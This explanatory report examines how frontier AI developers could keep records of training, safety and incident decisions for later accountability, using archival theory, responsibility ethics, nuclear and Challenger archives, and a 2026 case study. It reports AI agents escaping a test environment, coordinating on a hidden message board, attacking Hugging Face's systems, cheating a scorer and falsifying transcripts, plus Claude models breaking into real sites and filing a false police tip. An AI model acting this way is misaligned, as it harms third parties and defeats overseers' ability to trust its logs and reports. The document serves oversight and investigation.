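# Keeping records of frontier AI development decisions for later accountability

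## What is a record of an AI development decision, and who will need it?

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their staff decide what data to use, what behaviour to reward, which tests to run, when to release a model, and what to do when something goes wrong. These decisions leave traces in documents, messages, test results and computer logs. Keeping records for later accountability means preserving enough of those traces, in a form outsiders can trust, for someone to work out years later who decided what, on what evidence and over what objections.

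Much of the record of an AI development decision is informal. Suppose a product manager at a frontier developer writes in a work chat that the next model will go out on the 3rd of the month, two weeks earlier than planned. An engineer answers that one set of safety tests has not finished. The head of research replies that the early results look fine, two colleagues add a thumbs-up, and the date changes without anyone writing a memo. Institutions do now make decisions this way. According to Scientific American's *History depends on records that weren’t built to last*, email, chat apps and cloud documents hold the evidence of how governments and public figures reach decisions, and they often sit in commercial systems that survive for only a few product cycles.

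### How developers make a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into six stages that overlap in practice. Five steps are enough for tracking decisions.

The first decisions are about training data. Staff gather a huge number of examples from across the internet, remove duplicates, and filter out harmful material. If a model later helps a user make a biological weapon, an investigator will want to know who chose to leave certain virology papers in the data, and why.

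In the next stage, pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and gains broad general knowledge. New capabilities sometimes appear without warning, so someone may have to defend the decision to start a run of a given size, or to continue one after a strange intermediate result.

Developers then refine this base model in further training, called post-training. One method, reinforcement learning, rewards some outputs and penalises others. For computer code, the reward may depend on whether the program passes an automatic check. A person decides what earns the reward, and a careless choice can train a model to cheat the check.

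Evaluation means testing the model for abilities and dangerous behaviour. Developers usually alternate between tests and further training until the results satisfy them. At this stage, they decide which tests to run and what result counts as good enough.

The last step is release or internal use. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate their own research, with little outside oversight. A company that documented only its public launches would therefore have no record of some of its most consequential approvals. The thread about the release date belongs to this step, but it has its origins in earlier ones. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of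 decisions. A useful record has to include the earlier decisions that made the release inevitable, such as which evaluations the company ran and which incidents it classed as minor.

These decisions fall into three kinds. Training choices determine what goes into a model and what its training rewards. Safety deliberations are discussions of whether the evidence is good enough to continue training, to release a model or to use it internally; the chat thread is one, though a poor one. Incident handling covers how serious people judge a problem to be, whom they tell and what they switch off. In the July 2026 incident, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers had seen some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July.

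### The archivist's terms

A record is information that someone made or received in the course of an activity and kept as evidence of it. In its dictionary, the Society of American Archivists gives two purposes for records, to extend human memory and to support accountability. A record can be in any medium and need not be formal. The glossary by Daniels (1984), in *Archives and Records Management Resources*, which the US National Archives publishes, defines records as all recorded information that an organisation makes or receives and maintains. If a company's chat software deletes messages after a month, the company has not maintained them and so has no record of the thread. An engineer's private diary is not a record under this definition either, because Daniels classes it as personal papers, which belong to the individual.

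*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) divides records of an AI system into records *from* the system and records *about* it. Records from the system include logs of what a model did, which software can collect automatically. Records about the system cover how people commissioned, built, deployed and monitored it. The reasons for a decision are usually recorded only if someone writes them down, so a developer can have many logs but no record of why anyone approved a decision.

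An archive is a body of records kept for their lasting value, or the institution that keeps them. Provenance is the documented origin of a record and its chain of custody. An export of the chat thread has good provenance if it shows which workspace it came from, who exported it and who has held the file since, while an anonymous screenshot has almost none. Archivists also try to keep records in the order their creators left them. For example, someone who can see that the head of research answered the engineer's warning within a minute understands the warning differently.

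Appraisal is the archivist's judgement of which records are worth keeping. The Society of American Archivists lists provenance, content, authenticity, completeness and the cost of preservation among the factors that archivists may weigh. Daniels distinguishes between the primary value of records, for the activity that produced them, and their secondary value, for everyone else. Staff who clear out old messages are judging only the primary value. The thread's primary value is nearly gone on the day the model ships, but its secondary value may appear only years later, after some harm that nobody in the chat foresaw.

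Most deletion happens by rule, without anyone reading the messages. A retention schedule states how long an organisation keeps each kind of record before destroying or transferring it. The Society of American Archivists' *retention schedule* entry notes that schedules usually apply to a whole class of records, called a series. A rule that removes all chat messages after ninety days therefore deletes messages about a release decision along with routine ones. Organisations can make exceptions, and the society's *retention period* entry gives litigation as one reason to keep particular records longer.

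The custodian is the person or body that holds records and is responsible for them, but does not necessarily own them. Under what Daniels calls a deposit agreement, an archive takes physical custody while the donor keeps legal title. A frontier developer could in principle place its records with an outside institution on those terms.

Even a well-kept thread may lack the reasoning that a later reader most needs. Brandes (2026) observes in *Record Sufficiency* that organisations usually keep the inputs to a decision and its outcome, but less often the reasoning that connects them. In the example, the test logs and the new date survive, but not the reason why the unfinished tests did not matter. A decision record is a document that supplies this reasoning by stating what was decided, by whom, on what evidence and against what objections. When it is written also matters. Brandes draws on US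 administrative law, under which a court judges a government agency on the grounds the agency gave when it acted; the agency may later elaborate on those grounds but may not add new ones. The rule does not govern a private company's choice of release date, but the same problem arises there, because a reader who has only a later explanation cannot tell whether it is a rationalisation.

### Accountability and the problem of many hands

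*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article by Bovens about European government, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. This is narrower than everyday use, in which the word can mean almost any kind of good conduct. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The consequences range from fines to a ruined reputation, and a body other than the forum may impose them, as when a parliament acts on an ombudsman's report.

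Publishing information does not meet this definition. Openness can give a forum the information it needs, but Bovens points out that it does not ensure that any particular body will scrutinise it. A developer might publish a long account of its safety tests alongside the new model and never be asked about the two weeks it cut. Records have the same limitation, because on their own they only make it possible to answer for a decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that "the name is decoration" when no correction or sanction can result.

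Identifying who is responsible is hard in any case. *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) describes the "problem of many hands": when many officials contribute in many ways to a decision, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. In the chat thread, the manager made the proposal, the engineer warned without insisting, the head of research approved on partial results, and two colleagues agreed with a click. It may be unfair to blame only the most senior person, but blaming the company as a whole treats the engineer who objected and the manager who pressed for speed as equally responsible.

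*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) still asks which individuals are responsible, but with more care. It holds a person responsible for an outcome insofar as their act or omission helped to cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Much then depends on which excuses to accept. "Someone else would have done it" fails because if it excuses one person, it excuses all the others too. "I did not know" fails when the ignorance was deliberate or negligent. An executive need not have foreseen the particular mistake, only that mistakes of that kind were likely, as they are when staff have strong incentives to finish fast. "I had no choice" usually means that the alternatives were few and unpleasant, so anyone judging the case has to know what they were.

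Each excuse requires different evidence. To test a claim of ignorance, an investigator needs to know which results the head of research had opened before replying. To test a claim of compulsion, the investigator needs to know whether anyone had raised another option, such as releasing to a few customers first. Thompson also advises describing outcomes narrowly. It may be impossible to identify who is responsible for harm done by the model, but the decision to ship before the tests finished can be traced to one or two people.

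Thompson concedes that this method has a limit, because in a large disaster the faults of all the individuals combined can still look small beside the damage. Thompson therefore shifts part of the inquiry to the design of the organisation, and would make specific people answerable for monitoring and correcting it in future. In the example, investigators would ask who allowed a chat thread to change a release date at all, and the evidence would be in the company's procedures and their revision history. The 1980 article concerned public officials, but the later one also covers oil companies and banks, so the argument applies fairly easily to private developers. AI agents, however, may still be acting on a manager's request weeks after that manager has turned to other work, as Rosenbacke and colleagues note, and some steps in the chain will then have no human author.

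### The later readers

Regulators will probably be the first to ask for a record of a development decision. New rules such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI require developers to make periodic private reports. A regulator would compare the record with those reports to check, for example, whether the tests were complete on the day the company said they were.

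A court uses the record for a narrower purpose, to decide whether someone is liable for a particular harm. It asks who knew of the risk, when they knew, and what they did next, so exact words and times matter more than the general atmosphere of the office.

Public inquiries examine what happened and what should change, but some choose not to name who was responsible. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 interviewed hundreds of people, reviewed thousands of documents and chose not to blame individuals. One of its co-chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have blown the commission apart. Thompson thinks this political calculation had serious drawbacks, because an analysis that leaves out individual responsibility is a poor guide for the next person in the same job. An inquiry can choose whether to name people only if the records show who acted.

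Historians would use the record later, when there may be nobody left to punish. They would ask why two weeks seemed worth the risk, what the staff believed about their competitors, and whether such threads were normal. To answer the last question, they would also need ordinary threads, including those after which nothing went wrong.

The company also uses its own records, and is often the first to do so. Chappidi and colleagues list repair, debugging and preventing repeat incidents among the internal uses, and add that records can help campaign groups scrutinise a system and affected people challenge it. But an engineering team may no longer need a record once it has fixed the fault, decades before a historian would want to read it.

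### Whether an archive already exists

A handful of searches in 2026 of the web, news and research papers found no archive dedicated to the internal decisions of frontier developers. This is modest evidence that none exists, since a company could have deposited papers under a confidential agreement.

The Computer History Museum has collected material on AI for decades, and its *Artificial Intelligence at CHM* page lists "instructive failure" among the grounds for acquiring an item. The museum's software centre also records oral histories, according to its *Software History Center* page. Dwarkesh Patel's *The Scaling Era*, which the Foundation for American Innovation reviewed, is a published oral history that gathers interviews with Mark Zuckerberg, Demis Hassabis and other industry leaders. Interviews like these preserve what leaders chose to tell an interviewer.

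"The OpenAI Files" (June 2025) is a critical report that two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, assembled from outside the company, although its title suggests a collection of company papers. Fortune (2025) described it as drawing on a range of data and sources, and the Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) refers to hundreds of documented sources. The two groups were arguing against the company's restructuring, and they could select only from what was already public.

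Archivists have begun to worry about AI, but mostly about losing the systems themselves. In *Preserving AI*, Wiegert (2025) summarises Thomas Padilla's warning that constantly updated, closed systems may vanish before scholars can study them. A presentation in the Association of Canadian Archivists' *Preserving the Past, Generating the Future* urges OpenAI, Google and Meta to work with archivists to save their interfaces and underlying frameworks. But even from a perfectly preserved model, a reader could not learn who moved the release date. The reader would need the chat thread, which is held by the same company that would have to answer for the change.

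## Which records does an incident investigation need?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test in what was meant to be an isolated environment. They coordinated through an improvised message board, and most of them were looking for a way to cheat on the test. On 26 August, OpenAI and a team of outside investigators each published a report on the incident. OpenAI's was 37 pages long and the outside team's was 91 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Most of those pages are about the agents and the technology, with a few paragraphs on the decisions of the people running the agents.

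### What the outside investigators had

The outside team had two members from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave the team free use of its models, a benefit the team valued at about $400,000.

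The investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 agent transcripts and a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. Each transcript recorded an agent's instructions, reasoning, actions and results, and most were extremely long. The investigators also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. From this evidence they worked out that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack, mostly in the hope of learning how the test's automatic scorer worked.

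On the first visit, the investigators started with about 80 transcripts and received about 200 more after asking. They also received the full copy of the board, but only late on the last day. OpenAI had picked the transcripts by searching for known signs of the intrusion, so the team could not tell how much the search had missed. To find out, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could find the writer of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

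For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule to search for transcripts, selecting every agent in the test that had touched the main board between 7 and 13 July. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more. They estimate that the agents in this larger set account for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts capture a bit over 90% of it. The rest is missing partly because some transcripts stop early, and partly because the agents' working environments sometimes reset, which wiped the latest part of the record.

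The team did not learn until its third visit that agents had falsified some of the transcripts. At least 96 of them, about 7%, contain faked results. The fakes that the team found were small experiments, easy to spot, and meant to fool the scorer rather than people. The team cannot rule out better fakes that it missed. OpenAI is more reassuring in its own technical report, where it states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different logs. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and do not discuss the difference.

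### What they lacked

The transcripts included approximate start and end times for each run, but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct the action times with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, and checked the method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. The estimates were usually good, but the order of some events remained uncertain. For example, three agents seem to have faked results before another agent showed the rest of the board how to do it, but the investigators could not rule out that the estimated times were wrong.

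OpenAI also set the period in scope, which ran from 26 June to 13 July. Almost everything the team read came from 7 July or later, and they saw only one transcript from before 6 July. OpenAI had found agents using similar boards in training as early as May, and agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July, but both episodes fell outside the agreed period.

On 28 July, the day before it reached agreement with OpenAI, METR published its own list of questions for such inquiries. The agreement left out three of them: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

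About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that the investigators could not use. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and closed it to its own researchers as well. This is a reasonable security measure, but it kept the investigators from testing how the model would have behaved in slightly different circumstances.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the team's analysis ranked as the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed them, but they do not know. The log of the system that starts and stops such jobs would probably show whether a person gave the command.

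OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of these in the published version, and the team paraphrased some of the others. The terms did protect readers by letting the team describe the scope and conditions of their work and state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without a visible note. The team stated that it had not.

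Three people could not read all the material in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the team overlooked for some time, and left a large amount of data out of one draft chart. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One described a malicious submission to Hugging Face, filed under an innocent label, without making clear that it was deceptive. A later investigator would want to rerun the agents' searches, and would need the original prompts and results to do so. Some of these may be lost, since the team's appendix lists several scans from the first visit "and some other sweeps we no longer recall".

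### The messages from before 6 July

The two reports appear to conflict about whether the oldest messages survived. OpenAI writes that it took the board's server offline on 5 July and preserved its storage. Wijk and colleagues, relying on OpenAI's account, report that the switch to a fresh server on 6 July erased every message on the old board.

Both statements can be true. If staff set aside a copy of the old storage and then started an empty server, the messages would have disappeared from the live system but survived in the copy. OpenAI's report fits this reading, because its table of events dates the first post on the old board to 17:06 UTC on 12 May, and the report quotes a message from that day. But the quotation could also have come from the transcript of the agent that wrote the message.

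The investigators saw no board messages from between 26 June and 6 July, and had only OpenAI's assurance that no critical steps were missing. An inventory of the preserved storage would settle whether any were, by listing what staff copied and when, whether the copy includes the board, who holds it now and who has opened it since. This information is much quicker to record on the day than to reconstruct afterwards.

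### The decisions that people made

Nearly all the public evidence about staff decisions comes from OpenAI's own report. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not identify the team or say whom the team told. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to the cybersecurity test and found that its agents were using a server as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

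Late on 4 July the agents' traffic brought the server down, and on 5 July responders found that it was seriously compromised. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board at that time, or see the significance of the agents' communication. But its responders had identified the board on 27 June, eight days earlier. Either the information never reached the leaders, or it reached them in a form that they did not recognise as important.

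On Thompson's account of responsibility, negligent ignorance is no excuse. If the leaders had the ticket containing the June finding open on 5 July, they bear more responsibility than if the on-call staff had closed it without telling anyone. In the second case, an investigator would question the on-call staff and whoever designed the procedure for passing such findings upwards.

The experiments restarted on 7 July, and by 00:06 UTC on 8 July agents had reached the public internet again. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI approved the restart, while OpenAI writes only that the work resumed. Neither account records who approved it, which repairs that person had seen tested, or whether anyone objected.

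| Event | What is public, and from whom | Records that would settle the rest |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May: a team notices a message board and forbidden internet access | OpenAI gives the observation, but no names or follow-up | The team's messages, any ticket, a list of the people it told |
| 27 June: on-call staff advise against stopping the run | OpenAI gives the advice, but no names or reasons | On-call log, alert ticket, severity rating, messages to the staff running the test |
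| 5–6 July: leaders do not know of the board | OpenAI alone | Incident ticket with its access history, handover notes, minutes of briefings |
| 5–6 July: staff preserve the old storage and start a fresh server | OpenAI on the preservation, Wijk and colleagues on the erasure | Inventory of the copy, with its date and custodian |
| 7 July: OpenAI approves the restart | Wijk and colleagues on the approval, OpenAI on the restart | Signed approval with its conditions, test results, any objections |
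| 12 July: many agents stop at once | Wijk and colleagues, who cannot explain it | Job log, history of operators' commands |
| 19–20 July: staff stop the tests and connect them to Hugging Face | OpenAI, with times | Incident ticket, correspondence with Hugging Face |

An on-call system would normally produce most of these records, and OpenAI may well hold them. A record of the reasons for the advice of 27 June and the approval of 7 July is less certain to exist. If the approval was a chat message and the company deleted chats after ninety days, the message would have disappeared in early October unless someone had ordered it kept.

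OpenAI's plan for the future covers some of this. The company promises to define which signs of misbehaviour staff must report upwards, and to clarify who may pause a run, isolate a system or approve its return to service. This suggests that these rights were unclear in July, though OpenAI does not say so. It also says that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and that it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents, so more information may come out. Some may stay confidential, because outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, worked for OpenAI's lawyers, and companies can sometimes withhold such work as privileged.

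### The victim's log

Hugging Face kept a record that OpenAI did not control. It published its first account on 16 July, before anyone had identified the attacker. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 recorded events, from which AI agents reconstructed a timeline in hours. Investigators can have a complete record and still be unable to analyse it with the tools at hand. Hugging Face's staff had first tried commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. They switched to a model they could run on their own machines. The METR and Redwood team ran into similar filters at OpenAI, which removed them on request.

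Hugging Face followed with a longer technical timeline at the end of July, which Willison (2026) called extremely detailed. It lists about 17,600 actions in total, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026). Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the daily figures add up to 17,613, and that Hugging Face later corrected how long it said the attack lasted. The whole campaign took about four and a half days, and the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half. Anyone comparing the two companies' accounts needs to know which version of the timeline they are reading.

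The two companies compared evidence and discovered that they were investigating the same incident. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Hugging Face's record also supports the transcripts, which show the agents losing access on 13 July, the day Hugging Face reports having cut them off.

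The log shows the agents' actions against Hugging Face but not their reasoning, and it cannot show what anyone at OpenAI knew. Still, Hugging Face was in some ways more open with its evidence than OpenAI. Forlini notes that Hugging Face's report contains code and material from its own systems, while OpenAI's omits the prompt it gave the agents and the examples of their messages that its staff had shown at a conference three weeks earlier.

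### Incidents found in old transcripts

Some victims never notice an incident, so the developer's archive may hold the only evidence. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its stored cybersecurity tests on 23 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had not known about any of them, and neither had the two affected organisations it managed to reach. The earliest incident dated from April, and a ninety-day deletion rule would have removed most of that month's runs before the search began.

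Anthropic's first search missed an incident. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff found a batch that they had not counted among the runs with possible internet access. It contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automatic filter selected, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Anthropic had stored the missing batch all along but lacked a reliable list of which tests could reach the internet. Irregular, the outside company that built the test environments for these incidents, had part of that information. Other testers also hold records. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of a Claude model.

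Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because Claude had repeatedly written that it believed it was in a simulation. By September it considered that judgement too strong. Its researchers had restarted Claude Mythos 5 from various points in the original transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the targets were real did not meaningfully change its behaviour until that evidence became unambiguous. The transcript alone had supported the more comfortable explanation. To test that explanation, the researchers needed a working checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's parameters at one point in training. The METR and Redwood team had no access to OpenAI's main model, so they could not try the same experiment.

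In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions by Claude on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In one case, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Slow detection and slow notification can both cause such a delay, and different people may be responsible for each. An incident file should therefore record separately when the event happened, when the first alert came, when staff understood it, and when those affected were warned. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident gives all four dates: the agents got in on 11 July, the alert came on 19 July, and staff made the connection and told Hugging Face on 20 July.

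### The contents of an incident file

METR's list of 28 July is the most demanding published standard for this kind of access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR says investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts or use the original environments, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the deepest inquiries, METR adds ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

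*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, divides the causes of incidents into three kinds: factors in the system, such as its training data; factors in the context, such as a malicious instruction; and errors in the agent's understanding. All three appear in the OpenAI case. Training had sometimes rewarded cheating, some of the test's tasks were impossible, and the agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts. Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools, so that they can tell these causes apart.

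These proposals cover the agent well but the organisation around it in less detail. The table compares METR's list with a fuller one, which adds records that were missing or useful in the cases above.

| Part of the file | On METR's list? | What the METR and Redwood team had |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcripts, a time for each action, and the rule for selecting them | Transcripts only | About 1,300 transcripts and the selection rule, but no times for individual actions |
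| Messages and files that agents shared | Not separately | More than 70,000 from July, almost nothing from before 6 July |
| Prompts, limits on each run, scoring rules and network settings | In part, through the environments | Transcripts and explanations from staff |
| Working checkpoints of the models | Yes | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Training data and training transcripts | Yes | Out of scope |
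| Interviews | Yes | Nine researchers |
| Alerts, tickets, handovers, approvals and objections | No | Out of scope, apart from a few statements by OpenAI |
| Logs from victims and outside testers | No | Hugging Face's published timeline |
| The investigators' own searches and prompts | No | Their own notes, with gaps |

Critics thought the inquiry was far too restricted because the team could not run the model behind most of the activity or carry out ablation tests, and had to rely on one of the implicated models to read the evidence. If the agents had been scheming together, the agents analyzing the evidence might have covered for them. Wijk and colleagues concede much of this in their report, writing that they cannot rule out deception by the model they used.

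METR still says the exercise "sets an excellent precedent". OpenAI twice invited the investigators back when they reported gaps, and the share of activity they could see rose from about 30% to just over 90%. The investigators write that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from letting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their choices in drafting and in negotiating redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

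METR's next agreement gives its argument some support. Anthropic has granted METR an initial eight weeks, transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and access to staff who may share confidential information. The OpenAI inquiry is a fairly good precedent for working out what agents did, but a poor one for finding out who decided what, because an inquiry on the same terms would leave the advice of 27 June and the approval of 7 July as unclear as they are now.

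No developer could assemble the whole file for every incident. By May 2026 METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from the major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and it proposes that companies log all such events and investigate only the worst in depth. But staff have to decide what to keep before they know which incidents are serious. The alert of 27 June seemed minor to the people who handled it. It would be safer to open a small file at the first alert and suspend deletion of the related transcripts, messages and tickets until someone signs a decision to close the file. Under that rule, OpenAI would have opened a file by 27 June containing the alert, the advice, the reasons for it and the name of the person who gave it.

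## What did nuclear and space archives let investigators find out?

The records that frontier AI developers keep today may matter most to people who read them several decades from now. Nuclear and space programmes are old enough to show which records survive that long and what investigators can do with them. Most of these programmes belonged to governments with a legal duty to keep records, so the comparison with private AI companies is only partial.

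### An official history of the atomic bomb

General Leslie Groves commanded the Manhattan Project, the secret US programme that built the first atomic bombs. In late 1944, months before the first test, he commissioned a classified history of it. According to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan District History* page, several authors filled 36 volumes with statistics, engineering drawings, photographs and detailed indexes. They were asked to describe "just what the Manhattan District did, and how, when, and where", an assignment that didn't mention who made each decision or why.

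The editor, Gavin Hadden, was well placed to find documents. He was Groves's special assistant and kept Groves's records, according to the Nuclear Museum's biography of him. The official historian therefore worked for the man whose decisions he was recording.

Groves may have wanted the history as a defence against a congressional inquiry. He had reason to expect one, because the project had spent about $2 billion and told Congress very little. In a 1965 interview (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *General Leslie Groves's Interview*), he recalled advising the Secretary of War on how to keep a congressman away from Oak Ridge, one of the project's secret sites. His memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), recounts a fellow general's joke that the two of them should buy houses near the Capitol, since they would spend the rest of their lives in front of committees. ProQuest's microfilm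 guide to the history lists a 31-page chapter on the project's contacts with legislators.

All this evidence is circumstantial. The historian Alex Wellerstein, who writes the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, summarises a 2014 post on the subject by saying that Groves had "a special, secret place to look for answers" about the bomb's history. That suggests the history was meant as a reference work, though the same volumes would also have helped Groves prepare to testify. The motive affects how far to trust the history, since an author preparing a defence has reason to leave out the awkward parts.

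The history's security volume, which the Department of Energy released in 2014, showed that the project had conducted more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Wellerstein used a May 1946 memo, which Groves apparently wanted for the history, to test a common claim that American leaflets had warned Hiroshima and Nagasaki about the atomic bomb. A library had dated one such leaflet to 6 August 1945, but its text mentions the Soviet invasion of Manchuria, which began on 9 August. Wellerstein concluded on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog that no leaflet about the atomic bomb reached either city before it was bombed.

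The history also contains a serious mistake about espionage. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union, but the history's writers believed that prompt investigation had stopped any substantial amount of information from reaching foreign spies, as Aftergood (2014) reports in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*. They were probably sincere, but they could record only what the project's security officers knew. An official historian at OpenAI in June 2026 would have had the same difficulty with the agents' message board.

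Groves's working letters are probably a better source on his own conduct than the history. He kept a separate file of top-secret correspondence from 1942 to 1946, with some items chosen for their special interest to him, according to the catalogue entry for AIP's *Correspondence ("Top Secret") of the Manhattan Engineer District*. Slate's *A New Chilling Secret About the Manhattan Project Has Just Been Made Public* (2023) reported that newly declassified documents from this period showed Groves had misled Congress and the public about radiation, at first out of ignorance and in the end deliberately.

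Readers waited a long time for the complete Manhattan District History. An earlier microfilm edition left out restricted parts, as well as parts that its writers never finished or that never reached the National Archives. *DOE Releases Manhattan District History and Oppenheimer Personnel Hearing Transcript* (Hohenbrink, 2014) reports that the Department of Energy posted the whole set online over the twelve months ending in July 2014. Even then, parts of about a third of the volumes remained classified, and the department had overlooked the page with the mistaken claim about spies, which it released that September.

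### Historians with security clearance

The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the bomb programme in 1947, hired Richard Hewlett as its historian in 1957, gave him access to classified files, and let him publish. In 1962, Hewlett and Oscar Anderson published *The New World, 1939/1946*, the first volume of an official history of the commission.

The two historians could follow a decision from a committee in Washington to a factory in Tennessee and back. Few participants could have done this, because the project's secrecy rules had confined most of them to their own part of the work. But the historians needed more than access to the files. The physicist Henry Smyth had already found gaps in the paperwork when he wrote the government's first public account of the bomb, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, in 1945. Though he was writing only a few years after the events,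 he warns in a note on an early division of responsibilities that written records do not always adequately explain "what was in the minds of the men" involved. Historians who arrive while the participants are still in their jobs can ask them what they were thinking.

Hewlett and Anderson still worked for the agency they were writing about. Their notes cite many documents that were secret at the time, so readers could not check the interpretation until the government released the originals. A frontier developer could copy the arrangement by appointing a historian with access to its internal systems and a written right to publish. Without the right to publish, the company would have a history like Hadden's.

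### Routine paperwork and the Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the booster rockets. President Reagan appointed a commission led by William Rogers, a former secretary of state. It interviewed more than 160 people and collected almost 6,300 documents, totaling more than 122,000 pages. The collection went to the National Archives, where other researchers could use it.

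The commission learned that on the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised against flying in the cold. They feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the joints would be too stiff to work. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. The commission also found that NASA had repeatedly waived a formal restriction against launching before the O-ring problem was solved. Many people concluded that managers under pressure to stay on schedule had knowingly broken safety rules.

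The sociologist Diane Vaughan began her research with much the same idea, because she was looking for a case of organisational misconduct. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she describes how the archive changed her mind. Before every flight, engineers and managers had to present the condition of each part and justify any remaining risk in a series of formal reviews. Charts from these reviews survived, along with test reports and memos, so Vaughan could trace the record of the O-rings from flight to flight.

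The original design allowed for no damage to the O-rings from hot gas. In November 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, gas eroded one of them. Engineers ran tests, calculated how much erosion a ring could stand, and found that the damage was well within that limit. From then on, they could treat some erosion as expected. Worse damage followed in 1984 and 1985, and each time the engineers found a reason why the next flight would still be safe. The waivers that allowed these flights were part of the procedure. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. People who followed the rules accepted a little more risk at each step, until they were flying with a fault that the original designers would have rejected.

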